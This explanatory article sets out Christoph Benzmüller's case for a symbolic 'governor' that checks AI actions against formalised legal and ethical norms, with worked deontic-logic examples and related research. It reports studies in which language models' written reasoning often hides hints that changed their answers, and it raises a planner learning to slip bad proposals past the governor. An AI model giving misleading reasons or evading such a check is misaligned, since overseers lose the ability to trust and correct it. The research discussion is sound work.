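# Christoph Benzmüller's case for explicit, verifiable ethical reasoning in machines

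## What does Benzmüller propose, and what danger is it meant to prevent?

Christoph Benzmüller, a computer scientist at the University of Bamberg in Germany, proposes that before an AI system carries out a critical action, a separate program should check the action against legal and ethical rules that people have written in formal logic. The program would block any action that breaks a rule. Whether it allows or blocks an action, it would give reasons that a person can read and dispute.

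*Reasonable Machines* (2020), a manifesto by Benzmüller and the legal scholar Bertram Lomfeld, calls this second program an ethico-legal governor and likens it to a safety harness around an opaque machine. Benzmüller's *Symbolische Kontrolle für subsymbolische Künstliche Intelligenz?* (2025; "Symbolic control for subsymbolic artificial intelligence?") uses the term "symbolic protective shell" instead. The governor's rules form an ethico-legal theory, a set of legal or moral norms precise enough for a computer to reason with.

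### From theorem proving to machine ethics

Benzmüller made his career in automated theorem proving. A theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof that a statement follows from given assumptions, all written in a formal language. A model finder searches for a situation in which given statements are all true. Finding one can show that a set of assumptions is free of contradiction, or that a supposed conclusion does not follow from them.

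Benzmüller completed his doctoral thesis at Saarland University in 1999. It dealt with higher-order logic, a language for general statements about properties and functions as well as objects. He later developed the Leo provers for that logic with colleagues and students. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists world championships in higher-order theorem proving for Leo-II in 2010 and Leo-III in 2019. He has held a chair at the University of Bamberg since 2022 and is an adjunct professor at Freie Universität Berlin.

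Benzmüller received the most public attention for his work on the existence of God. The logician Kurt Gödel had left a version of the ontological argument, which tries to derive God's existence from definitions and axioms alone. With Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo and others, Benzmüller analysed variants of it on the computer. Leo-II found a contradiction in Gödel's version that nobody had noticed, while the provers verified every step of an amended version by the logician Dana Scott. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2020) names the success of such experiments as a core motivation for turning to law and ethics. An ethical theory is also a set of principles in contested vocabulary, and a contradiction in it can go unnoticed for a long time.

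The 2025 chapter adds a more personal account. For his diploma thesis, Benzmüller formally specified a medical computer program so that theorem provers could verify its properties, and his doctoral work aimed to make the provers stronger. He thought the goals of building safe systems and building powerful ones could support each other. In recent years, he writes, the gap between them could hardly have grown wider, because the public has come to equate AI with only one of its two traditions.

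Those traditions are symbolic and subsymbolic AI. Symbolic AI works on representations that mean something to a reader, such as rules and logical formulas. Subsymbolic AI, such as deep neural networks, stores what it learns in numerical weights that mean nothing individually. In a symbolic program for calculating tax, each tax rule has its own line, so a programmer can find a wrong line and correct it, but a network trained on tax returns has no such line. Benzmüller worries that the statistical correlations a network learns are at odds with the idea of provably correct behaviour. He therefore favours hybrid AI, which combines the two traditions. The governor is one hybrid design, in which a symbolic system checks what a learned system proposes.

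The symbolic part needs a logic for norms. Deontic logic extends ordinary logic, which deals with what is the case, to cover what ought to be the case. In the usual notation, O*p* means that *p* is obligatory. Something is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory (F*p* = O¬*p*) and permitted when its opposite is not obligatory (P*p* = ¬O¬*p*). The simplest system, standard deontic logic, also has an axiom that nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden, ¬(O*p* ∧ O¬*p*). This system copes badly with duties that arise only once someone has broken another duty, which are common in law. Benzmüller and his coauthors therefore work with a range of more elaborate deontic logics.

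### Where the explicit agent and the governor came from

The idea of a machine that reasons explicitly about ethics owes much to James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (Moor, 2006) distinguished several senses in which a machine can be an ethical agent, and his *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* explained them to general readers three years later. A digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is an ethical impact agent, because its workings have good or bad consequences. A cash machine that checks the balance before it pays out is an implicit ethical agent, because its designers built in a safeguard. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to different situations and can work out a reasonable answer when they conflict. Normal adult humans are the prime example of full ethical agents, which also have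 consciousness, intentionality and free will.

Moor recommended that research aim for explicit agents, because he thought implicit ethics too modest for increasingly autonomous machines and full agents might never exist. Since people often disagree about ethics, he thought asking an explicit agent for its justifications was a more credible test than comparing its decisions with those of people. Benzmüller's design provides such justifications, but unlike Moor's picture, it does not require the ethical knowledge to be inside the machine that plans the actions. In the 2025 chapter, an ordinary AI system becomes part of an explicit ethical agent when engineers add the governor to it.

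The governor comes from military robotics. In 2009 Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, with funding from the US Army Research Office, described an "ethical governor" for armed autonomous robots. They named it after James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe limits. The component sits between the robot's control system and its actuators. It holds prohibitions, drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and obligations, drawn from the rules of engagement. The robot may fire only if the shot violates no prohibition, at least one obligation requires it, and a further routine finds a weapon and a firing position that keep collateral damage acceptable. If any of these conditions fails, the governor suppresses the shot and notifies the planning system, which can look for an alternative. Arkin's group built a prototype in simulation,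 and one of its rules forbade attacks on targets close to a cultural landmark.

Benzmüller and colleagues cite this work when discussing practical applications, and they adopt its checkpoint largely unchanged. Their own contribution concerns what goes into it. The constraints in Arkin's prototype used propositional logic, which treats whole statements as indivisible units. LogiKEy, the framework developed by Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, lets users build and test normative theories in much richer logics, and change both the theory and the underlying logic.

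### One action on its way through the governor

The LogiKEy paper, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2020, divides the architecture into a planner, a governor (which it calls an "explicit ethical reasoner"), an ethico-legal theory, and data that the planner and governor can both use. One of its examples is the smart home, which processes personal data around the clock and so falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law.

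For example, a house's planner might be tasked with lowering the energy bill. If a tariff broker offers a discount to customers who share their data, the planner might suggest sending the broker three months of room-by-room occupancy records. A governor keeps that upload from starting automatically. The engineers have classed any disclosure to outsiders as critical, so the suggestion goes to the governor before any data is sent.

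The governor receives the suggested action, pointers to the relevant facts, and the ethico-legal theory. The facts include that the records show when each resident is at home, that the broker is an outside company, and that the residents have agreed to the use of the records for heating and nothing else. The theory includes a rule, far simpler than the GDPR, that forbids passing personal data to an outside party unless the person concerned has consented to that use. It also defines personal data to include records that reveal the movements of an identifiable person.

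The governor now searches for a proof. The records reveal the movements of identifiable people, so they are personal data. The broker is an outside party, and the residents' consent does not cover tariff offers, so the upload is forbidden. The governor returns this verdict with the rule, definition and facts used in the proof, and the records stay in the house. As in Arkin's design, a refusal could prompt the planner to try something else, such as asking the residents for consent. If they agree, the facts change and the old proof no longer holds. The system's designers must choose whether that is enough to allow the upload or whether the governor must also find explicit permission.

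The logic can help only if someone has classed the action as critical and the facts are true. The classification matters because Benzmüller and colleagues insist on a prior check only for the most critical actions. The facts matter because valid reasoning from false ones can still lead to the wrong decision. If the house's occupancy records are labelled as device diagnostics, for example, the definition of personal data is never applied to them, and the governor may approve the upload.

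These steps are the same however the planner arrived at its suggestion. The planner may be a neural network, a rule-based program or a mixture, because the check applies only to the proposed action. In Benzmüller's view, safety then depends on the protective shell, which has to work correctly and whose correctness engineers should ideally be able to verify, while the system inside it may remain unpredictable. He mentions a further advantage for some critical applications, where operators would rather not disclose how the inner system works because they fear someone might manipulate it.

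Because the governor is independent of the planner, its explanation gives grounds for allowing or forbidding the upload but does not explain why the planner chose it. Benzmüller and Lomfeld accept this limitation, comparing it to the way people act on intuition and justify themselves afterwards. The LogiKEy paper describes the governor as an additional layer over a system that ideally has solid ethical competence of its own.

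### The danger, and Benzmüller's public views

In their 2020 manifesto, Benzmüller and Lomfeld list the fields where such a check seemed most urgent: self-driving cars, weapon systems, triage in hospitals and pandemics, predictive policing, support for legal judgments, and credit scoring. They argue that machines in these fields inevitably decide moral and legal questions. When the decision process is hidden, outsiders have trouble seeing how a decision came about and intervening in it.

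Benzmüller discusses risk most fully in the 2025 chapter. He last consulted its online sources in July of that year, and the Bamberg repository reissued the published text in February 2026. As of December 2026, he seems to have published no later statement on risk or regulation, so his views may have changed since.

In 2025, Benzmüller was increasingly worried about the unreflective use of powerful but imperfect AI systems in very critical fields, including the military. Among their flaws he lists language models' invented answers, results without testable reasons, and poor training data, which produces poor systems. On this account, the danger lies largely in people's haste to hand critical decisions to systems that are capable enough to be tempting but too unreliable to trust.

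Strong AI plays a smaller part. By this Benzmüller means AI that surpasses human abilities in all or almost all fields, and he wrote that, from his point of view, it was not immediately foreseeable. He thought it would require combining symbolic and subsymbolic techniques, unless someone could convincingly explain why symbolic abilities should suddenly develop from data-driven learning alone. He still wanted safety to receive the greatest attention. These views are compatible because a credit-scoring system can do serious harm without any general intelligence.

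He has also considered more dramatic failures. In the title of a 2020 plenary lecture in Hangzhou, he asked whether normative reasoning after the fact can keep AI systems from "going rogue". The titles of his 2023 keynote, *Reasonable, Trusted AI through Symbolic Ethico-legal Control and Reflection?*, and the 2025 chapter are also questions. This phrasing fits his cautious claim in the chapter, where he calls protective shells a very promising approach for critical fields but does not call them a solution.

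Benzmüller says he has always supported calls for sensible regulation and has urged the utmost caution in especially critical applications, above all against the rushed development and use of AI by the military. He regards the EU's AI Act, which grades its requirements by level of risk, as a good start. He thinks governments now need to implement it properly, extend the approach internationally and stick with it. He expects critical fields to need very different solutions from one another, which is inconsistent with using a single governor for every purpose.

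Safe systems of this kind also need time and money, and Benzmüller is less hopeful about getting them. Towards the end of the 2010s he sought funding for hybrid and safe AI, both nationally and in Berlin, without success. He blames this partly on a hesitant funding policy that aimed more at catching up with others, for instance in purely subsymbolic AI, than at getting ahead, though this is his own account as the applicant. The LogiKEy research did receive support from other sources. The Volkswagen Foundation funded Benzmüller's part through a project on rational argumentation in politics, and the EU's Horizon 2020 programme supported Parent and van der Torre through a project on legal texts.

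## Why add explicit rules and reasons to a machine that can learn?

A governor requires experts to write down norms, choose a logic for them and keep both up to date, whereas a large neural network learns a good deal about law and morality from its training data. Benzmüller gives three reasons for adding a governor anyway. Engineers can verify a small checker more easily than a large network. People can read, dispute and correct norms that are written in one place. And if a machine gives reasons for its actions, people can hold it to account in something like the way they hold each other to account.

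### A smaller thing to verify

Verifying a program, in the strict sense, means proving mathematically that it meets its specification. It is hard even to write a specification for a large network, because nobody knows how to define "drives considerately" in terms of camera pixels and steering angles. The governor is easier to specify. Given a theory, some facts and a proposed action, it should report a violation whenever one follows logically. This is why Benzmüller focuses on the protective shell rather than the system inside it.

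Benzmüller and Lomfeld argue that understanding the network better would not be enough. Attackers can provoke a mistake by slightly altering an input, and biased data affects the network's weights. An engineer who finds such a fault still has to remove it, which is harder if the system keeps learning while in use.

The argument is sound for the step from norms and facts to a verdict, but weaker for the system as a whole. The facts may come from a neural network, such as one that decides whether the shape ahead of a car is a pedestrian. No proof can show that the formal norms capture the law or moral view they stand for. Benzmüller himself lists serious weaknesses of symbolic AI: it is fragile when its field changes, often only experts can adapt it, and it suits narrow, clearly defined tasks. He writes that the manual work can be excessive or almost impossible in complex and fast-changing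 fields. Road traffic and war are such fields, and they are among the places where he and his coauthors most want a governor.

### The prime number parrot

Benzmüller illustrates the advantage of written rules with a thought experiment. Suppose someone labels every whole number from one to a billion, green for primes and red for the rest, and trains a neural network on the labels. Benzmüller calls the result the prime number parrot. It would be very fast, would easily outperform him on numbers up to a billion, and might match most people at guessing beyond that. But it would not understand what a prime number is. If someone wanted to know why 999,999,937 is prime, the only answer would be that it was labeled green in the training data. If the network misclassified 1,999,999,927, a prime outside its training range, nobody could point to the faulty step. In a written algorithm for testing primes,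 as in the tax program, a programmer could find the mistake and explain it to others.

Norms should be open to revision. If a regulator narrows what counts as consent, an engineer can change one definition in the governor, whereas a learned model usually needs further training. The change may still have effects elsewhere, because it applies to every proof that uses the definition. Engineers can rerun old cases to look for these effects, and a model finder can help them test whether the new definition contradicts other norms.

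The parrot example is less convincing as an argument about learned systems in general. The parrot is trained only on labels, while a language model's training text includes definitions of primes, proofs about them and programs that test for them. Benzmüller nevertheless concludes more broadly that exploring new abstract theories requires a symbolic language and a deep understanding of it, and he saw too little support for such work in purely subsymbolic systems.

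Learned systems can do more than comparing them to parrots implies, at least with symbolic help. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which was enough for a silver-medal score. AlphaProof's neural network had learned to search for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

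The same result supports Benzmüller's case for symbolic checking. No one had to trust AlphaProof's network, because Lean had checked its arguments. A governor would work similarly, with a learned system proposing and a symbolic one checking. However, people had translated the olympiad problems into Lean beforehand. Norms would be harder to translate, because lawyers and philosophers seldom agree on what a norm requires as exactly as mathematicians can readily agree on what an olympiad problem states.

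### Reasons as people give them

Benzmüller and Lomfeld begin their argument from accountability with psychology. They draw on Jonathan Haidt, who holds that moral judgement begins with emotional intuition and that reasoning mostly follows, and on Daniel Kahneman's distinction between a fast, intuitive "System 1" and a slow, deliberate "System 2". People thus often act first and find their reasons later. They argue that society copes with this because others can disregard what originally moved a person if the action and the reasons for it meet shared moral or legal standards. They call this the social reasoning model. Exchanging reasons keeps a legal or moral order coherent among people with different values, and may eventually change their intuitions.

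Benzmüller and Lomfeld transfer the model to machines. The opaque network corresponds to intuition, and a slower layer justifies and controls its decisions. They propose two ways to build that layer. A symbolic reasoner could use deontic logic to reconstruct the network's decision from legal or moral standards, or to justify it with a different argument. Alternatively, engineers could train a second neural network on legal and ethical cases to produce reasons for the first network's output. The second network would be opaque too, but Benzmüller and Lomfeld consider this less of a problem as long as its reasons consistently meet the prescribed standards. They also suggest combining the two approaches.

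The parallel with people seems limited, because someone who gives a bad reason can lose a job, pay damages or promise to do better, and none of this has an obvious counterpart for a machine. The German version of the manifesto appeared in *KI als Laboratorium?* (2020), by Ammon, Beck and colleagues, alongside a more sceptical essay by the philosopher Birgit Beck and the AI researcher Aljoscha Burchardt. They insist that machines do not do ethics and that people cannot simply delegate moral and legal responsibility to technology. A governor is compatible with this view if its reasons can be traced to people. In the manifesto, regulating bodies define the norms, so a person harmed by a decision could see which norm the machine applied and challenge the body that wrote it.

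### After the decision, before the action

The manifesto's acceptance of after-the-fact reasons seems to clash with something Benzmüller wrote a year later. In *Value-Oriented Ethico-Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy* (2021), he and the logician David Fuenmayor dismissed simple calls for transparency and explanation because of their "posthoc nature". They argued that such explanations are hardly suited to preventing disasters and might even invite attacks.

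The conflict largely disappears if we separate the network's decision from its execution. The network proposes an action, and the governor looks for reasons for or against it before the action can go ahead. Because these reasons are found after the proposal is made, they can't explain how the network reached it, but the governor can still use them to block the action. This answer works only for a component that can block actions. A module that only commented on a car's actions afterwards would fit the social reasoning model, but the 2021 criticism would still apply to it.

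The abstract's complaint applies most directly to explainable AI, which tries to describe what happens inside a model, for instance by showing which parts of an input most influenced the output. Such a method might show that a loan was refused mainly because of the applicant's postcode, but deciding whether that is unlawful discrimination requires a norm. A governor has the norm but could miss the problem if the facts it is given don't include the postcode's influence. The two approaches therefore need each other, as Benzmüller and Lomfeld say. They consider explicit justification the more promising addition, but expect reasons to be easier to find the more engineers know about what triggered a decision.

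### Justification and rationalisation

A clever advocate can defend almost any decision, and a machine built to search for justifications might do the same. An example in the German manifesto shows the danger, though it is meant to illustrate how the method works. A self-driving car does not swerve to avoid a pedestrian. One could justify this by the owner's interest in the passengers' survival, or by the risk that a sudden manoeuvre would pose to bystanders. Other socially accepted reasons compete with these, including the number of lives at risk, the passengers' acceptance of the danger, the equal standing of pedestrians and passengers, and public trust in road safety. With so many reasons available, a search could probably justify swerving as well.

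The manifesto describes governors as searching for "possible justifications", which is a different computation from assessing whether an action complies with a given theory, as Benzmüller and colleagues describe. Let *a* be the proposed action and *D* the facts. The search succeeds if it finds any acceptable set of reasons *R* that, together with *D*, supports *a*. It can ignore all the reasons against the action. A compliance check uses a theory *T* that people fixed before the action was proposed, and tests whether *T* ∪ *D* ⊢ F*a*, meaning that the norms and facts together prove that *a* is forbidden. A single proof of a violation is enough to stop the action, no matter how many reasons support it.

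Real norms conflict, so *T* must also specify which of them takes priority. The German text suggests justifying a decision by ranking the competing reasons in the given situation. The governor is still checking compliance if regulators fix that ranking in advance, but the machine can rationalise again if it may choose the ranking after seeing the proposal.

The second-network option is more exposed to this objection, because its reasons need not follow from any fixed theory. Research on language models' stated reasoning gives some idea of the risk. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions and planted hints in the prompts, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a particular answer. Where a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged it. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%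 across models. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only about 28.6% of their final answers, which are what the public would normally read. The rates depend on the scoring method, and three methods applied to the same cases differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

The moral reasons a language model gives may not match its choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared the moral explanations of 13 language models with psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Nearly all the models overwhelmingly gave explanations typical of the highest stages, which appeal to general principles, but some paired them with choices typical of lower stages.

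Neither study tested a separate network that justifies another network's decisions. Benzmüller and Lomfeld could also reply that their model never required the stated reasons to match the causes of a decision. But people use reasons to predict what will happen next. An applicant who is told that a low income led to a refusal will expect a higher income to help, but it may not if the postcode was decisive. A symbolic governor cannot explain the planner's choice either, but its proof explains the governor's own verdict. If an engineer removes a rule that every proof of a violation depends on, the governor no longer classifies the action as forbidden.

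### Learning from judgements

Researchers have long disagreed about where a machine's norms should come from. In *Moral Machines* (2008), Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen described top-down approaches that start from stated principles, bottom-up approaches in which a machine learns from examples and experience, and hybrids of the two. Benzmüller's governor is top-down, but his overall position is hybrid because he places stated norms over a system that may have learned its own. He thinks the two sets of norms could adjust to each other. The manifesto suggests using the exchange of reasons to train the intuitive layer, so that the differences between the layers gradually disappear. This training would have to reward acceptable actions rather than acceptable descriptions of them, or the planner might learn to get bad proposals past the governor.

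Delphi, a system the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, shows how much a machine can learn from the bottom up. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe training a language model with 11 billion parameters on 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations, mostly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. On situations it had not seen, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgements 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, which had no such training. It also handled context that would be tedious to write into rules. Its verdict on killing a bear was "it's wrong", on killing a bear to save a child "it's okay", and on killing a bear to please a child "it's wrong".

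The team had good reasons to start from examples. Rules tend to break down in unfamiliar situations, and principles such as "do not lie" and "do not hurt your loved ones" conflict. Using a large collection of other people's judgements also leaves less room for the researchers' own values. Delphi's creators had presented it as a description of what people think, but *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that a moral judgement is inherently a claim about what ought to be. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that visitors to the website soon got Delphi to give racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. Within days, the site added a disclaimer.

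Jiang and colleagues' attempts to repair Delphi are a test of Benzmüller's claim that explicit norms are easier to correct. They combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups and found that Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of cases, most often for poor or homeless people. After they collected more judgements and trained an improved version, the figure fell to 0.7%. In a formal theory, one rule giving these rights to every person would cover all 213 groups, but it could not tell the bear cases apart.

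The team then built a hybrid. It splits a situation into parts, judges them using Delphi and ten written moral principles, and looks for the overall judgement that best resolves the contradictions. Its accuracy was 3.7% higher on hostile test questions and 2.0% lower on ordinary ones. By 2025 the team held that machine morality would benefit from both learned judgements and top-down constraints, a position close to Benzmüller's. An important difference for safety is that other judgements can outweigh a written principle in the Delphi hybrid, whereas a prohibition in the governor stops the action.

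### Training on written principles

AI companies have found another way to combine the two approaches. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in 2024, teaches a model the text of safety policies and trains it to reason about them before it answers. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution. These norms are explicit, and where a company publishes them, anyone can read and dispute them. Companies can also write them using the full range of ordinary language, without translating them into logic. But a new sentence in the document affects the model's behaviour only through training or instructions, and no proof shows that a particular action complies with the text.

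In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested how reliably GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4 reason about norms. One part of the benchmark contained 640 short inferences about obligation and permission. GPT-4o got 84.2% of them right without examples, and 97.0% after seeing one worked example of each pattern. Most of the models had trouble with the simple step from "obligatory" to "permitted", but tended to accept the logically equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory".

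Some of these mistakes are debatable. Given the premise that people must look after their health, GPT-4o did not conclude that they "can choose to" do so. That makes sense in everyday English, where "can choose" suggests that the matter is optional. Common sense also interfered with logic, which is more worrying. Without examples, GPT-4o scored 94.0% when the statements agreed with common sense and 72.3% when they contradicted it. All five models date from 2024 and much stronger ones have replaced them, so these figures are a poor guide to how often current models make such mistakes.

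A theorem prover is not subject to this kind of interference, because it applies the same rules whatever the sentences are about. But it also derives conclusions that people reject. A prover using standard deontic logic would confirm that "You must post the letter" implies "You must post the letter or burn it", an oddity that the philosopher Alf Ross pointed out in 1941.

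## How does a computer check an action against a law or an ethical theory?

Ross's paradox comes from the logic, so rewording the norm about the letter would not remove it. In LogiKEy, Benzmüller and colleagues keep the logic separate from the norms by dividing the work into three layers. The bottom layer holds logics and combinations of logics. The middle layer holds ethical and legal theories written in one of those logics, and the top layer holds applications, such as a smart home's governor.

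Each layer builds on the one below, but a problem at the top can force a change further down. If a governor returns an absurd verdict in a test, the engineers may have described the case wrongly, a lawyer may have misread a norm, or the logic may lead to conclusions that no lawyer would accept. Earlier systems made the last fault hard to repair because each was tied to a particular logic. Benzmüller and colleagues allow the logic to be changed because they expect the search for the most suitable deontic logic to continue for quite some time. Different applications may also need different logics, for example to handle time, knowledge or exceptions to rules.

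### Norms as statements about possible worlds

Writing a theorem prover for even one elaborate deontic logic is slow, specialised work. LogiKEy avoids this work with embeddings, which define each logic inside higher-order logic (HOL) so that existing HOL provers can reason in it. Most of the experiments use Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which people write definitions and proofs and the software checks every step. Its tools include Sledgehammer, which passes a question to several automatic provers, and Nitpick, a model finder.

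The embeddings rely on possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. "The company has erased the data" is true in some worlds and false in others, so an embedding treats the sentence as a property that a world either has or lacks. Negation and the other connectives are then easy to define: ¬φ is the property a world has when it lacks φ. For standard deontic logic, a relation *R* links each world to the worlds that are ideal from its standpoint, and obligation becomes

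O φ := λ*w*. ∀*v*. (*R w v* → φ *v*).

φ is obligatory at world *w* if φ holds in every world *v* that is ideal from *w*. This definition turns a question about duties into an ordinary higher-order logic (HOL) statement about worlds. If every world has at least one ideal world, nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden, which is the extra axiom of standard deontic logic.

System E, a logic by the Swedish philosopher Lennart Åqvist, replaces the division into ideal and non-ideal worlds with a ranking. "ψ is obligatory given φ", written O(ψ/φ), is true when all the best φ-worlds are ψ-worlds. A φ-world counts as best if it is at least as good as every φ-world. With ⪰ for "at least as good as", the HOL version is

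∀*w*. ((φ *w* ∧ ∀*v*. (φ *v* → *w* ⪰ *v*)) → ψ *w*).

An unconditional duty Oψ is a duty under a condition that always holds, so it depends on the best worlds overall. The embedding takes about 30 lines in Isabelle/HOL. The logic still has Ross's oddity, in which a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it, because if you post the letter in all the best worlds, you also post it or burn it in all of them. The logic's advantage is in handling cases where someone has already broken a duty.

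### Data that should have been processed lawfully

Benzmüller and colleagues illustrate this with an example from data protection law. It has four statements:

1. A company must process personal data lawfully, for instance with the person's consent.
2. If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them.
3. If it has processed data lawfully, it must keep them.
4. The company has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

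The first two norms come from the GDPR. The third could come from the company's contract with the customer, and the fourth statement is a fact. The duty to erase is a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies when the company has broken its duty to process data lawfully. Lawyers would see nothing strange in combining these four statements.

Let *l* mean that the company processes the data lawfully and *e* that it erases them. The LogiKEy paper's version in standard deontic logic then comes down to four formulas: (1) O*l*, (2) ¬*l* → O*e*, (3) O(*l* → ¬*e*) and (4) ¬*l*. The contradiction takes three steps:

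- From (2) and (4), erasing the data is obligatory: O*e*.
- Standard deontic logic lets us distribute an obligation over "if … then", so (3) gives O*l* → O¬*e*. With (1), keeping the data is obligatory: O¬*e*.
- The logic's extra axiom, ¬(O*e* ∧ O¬*e*), rules out having both duties.

In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Isabelle proved the contradiction within a few milliseconds, and its provers also derived a duty to kill Mary, a person the norms do not concern. A governor using this theory could prove any proposed action both forbidden and obligatory.

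Moving the obligation sign removes the contradiction, but the resulting formula gives no useful guidance after the violation. If the duty to erase is written as O(¬*l* → *e*), it already follows from O*l*. So does O(¬*l* → ¬*e*), which would require the company to keep the unlawfully processed data. The example has the structure of a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. In *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026) report that, of four ways of writing Chisholm's sentences, one is inconsistent and each of the others makes at least one sentence redundant.

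In system E, the norms become O*l*, O(*e*/¬*l*) and O(¬*e*/*l*). Three worlds are enough to satisfy them:

| Rank | Processing | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Best | lawful | kept |
| Middle | unlawful | erased |
| Worst | unlawful | kept |

Processing is lawful in the best world, so lawful processing is obligatory. The company erases the data in the better of the two unlawful worlds, so erasure is obligatory given unlawful processing. It keeps the data in the only lawful world, so keeping them is obligatory given lawful processing. Before the company erases Peter's data, it is in the worst world, which is regrettable but not contradictory. If Mary is alive in the best world, there is no duty to kill her. Nitpick likewise found a model of the norms in system E and a counterexample to the duty to kill Mary.

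### Asking about the duty that applies now

A governor needs the right query as well as consistency. Suppose the planner now proposes to erase Peter's data. If the governor checks what is obligatory without any condition, system E returns the duty to keep them, O¬*e*, because in the best world the company processed the data lawfully and kept them. Any ranking that satisfies the norms gives the same result. The first norm makes all the best worlds lawful, so they are among the best lawful worlds, and in those the company keeps the data. Adding the violation to the list of facts does not change the answer, since an obligation in system E does not depend on which world is the actual one. The governor would therefore block the erasure that the GDPR requires.

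The condition has to include the violation. Given ¬*l*, erasing the data is obligatory and keeping them is forbidden. But the governor cannot put every current fact into the condition. The formula O(φ/φ) is an axiom of system E, so if the condition includes the fact that the data have not been erased, keeping them trivially becomes obligatory. The condition should include what the company can no longer change, such as the unlawful processing, and leave out what the company still has to decide.

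A logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones builds in this distinction. It separates the worlds still open to an agent from a wider set that includes missed opportunities. Ideal obligations concern the wider set, and actual obligations concern only what is still open. Neither kind can require something already settled. In the example, the company's ideal duty is still lawful processing, but its actual duty is erasure, if it can still erase the data. With this logic, the engineers don't have to write the violation into each query, but they still have to specify which worlds are open.

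### An ethical theory on the computer

The data example is short enough to check by hand. To test the method on a full philosophical argument, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, formalised the Principle of Generic Consistency by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. The principle holds that any agent must, on pain of contradicting itself, accept that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being. Its main steps are:

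1. I act voluntarily for some purpose, so I am a purposive agent.
2. My purpose is good in my eyes.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I have a claim right to them.
6. Every purposive agent has a claim right to its freedom and well-being.

The argument uses the word "I", whose reference depends on the speaker, so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller combined Carmo and Jones's logic with David Kaplan's logic of such expressions. In the combined logic, a sentence is true or false relative to both a speaker's context and a possible world. They also needed quantifiers over both individuals and purposes. On their definition, an agent has a right to something if it ought ideally to be the case that nobody interferes with the agent's having it.

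They then added axioms to connect the argument's terms: agents regard their purposes as good, every purpose requires freedom and well-being, an agent can have or lack both, and being a purposive agent is essential to anyone who is one.

Most of the moral content enters between steps 4 and 5. By one axiom, the agent ought to pursue a necessary good. The proof then uses the principle that "ought" implies "can", so if I ought to have freedom and well-being, it must be possible for me to have them. Another axiom connects this possibility with other people's non-interference, which gives the claim right. The last step needs no further moral premise, because nothing in the proof depends on who "I" is.

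Isabelle checked the full derivation. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller found and repaired what they describe as minor issues in Gewirth's argument. They did not set out to defend the theory, and the derivation does not show that its premises are true. Someone who doubts that valuing one's own freedom gives other people any duty can still reject the conclusion, but the formalisation identifies the axioms that such a critic has to deny.

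### What "verified" covers

Calling a result "verified" here involves two separate claims. One is that the conclusion follows from the axioms in HOL. Sledgehammer's external provers may find the proof, but Isabelle then rebuilds it using trusted methods, and this step occasionally fails. In *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL*, Benzmüller (2025) tested a simple modal logic. With the best-performing embedding, the provers found proofs for 36 of 38 valid statements, but Isabelle could not rebuild two of those proofs. Nitpick refuted all five invalid statements.

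The other claim, which logicians call faithfulness, is that the embedding matches the intended logic. For system E, this means that a formula is valid in every ranking of worlds exactly when its HOL translation is valid. If the translation were wrong, Isabelle could certify a correct proof about the wrong notion of duty. Benzmüller, Ali Farjami and Xavier Parent proved faithfulness for system E with pen and paper, and *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018) proves it for Carmo and Jones's logic. The LogiKEy paper warns that such proofs do not guarantee a bug-free implementation, so it also recommends testing on benchmarks.

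In 2025, Benzmüller began to move these proofs into Isabelle itself. He defines the same logic twice. A "deep" embedding stores formulas as data and evaluates them with a separate function, while a "shallow" one identifies formulas with properties of worlds, as above. He first showed that the two agree for propositional modal logic, which has no quantifiers. The proof covers each way of building a formula, and Isabelle completes it automatically.

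Quantifiers make faithfulness harder to prove. The shallow embedding has only countably many variables, too few to name every individual in an uncountable domain. Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) solved this in *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* by proving in Isabelle that every model with such a domain contains a countable one in which the same formulas are true. Their result assumes that the same individuals exist in all worlds. For system E and Carmo and Jones's logic, faithfulness still seems to depend on the pen-and-paper proofs.

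HOL itself could also contain an error. In *HOL in HOL*, Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) used Isabelle to prove that the core of the logic is sound, complete and free of contradiction. To rule out contradiction, they needed only a model with a single individual, because the core has no axiom that requires infinitely many. They point out that LogiKEy's embedded logics do not assume such an axiom either. Isabelle's own logic does include an axiom of infinity, so the proof uses a stronger system to certify a weaker one.

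### When the prover finds no answer

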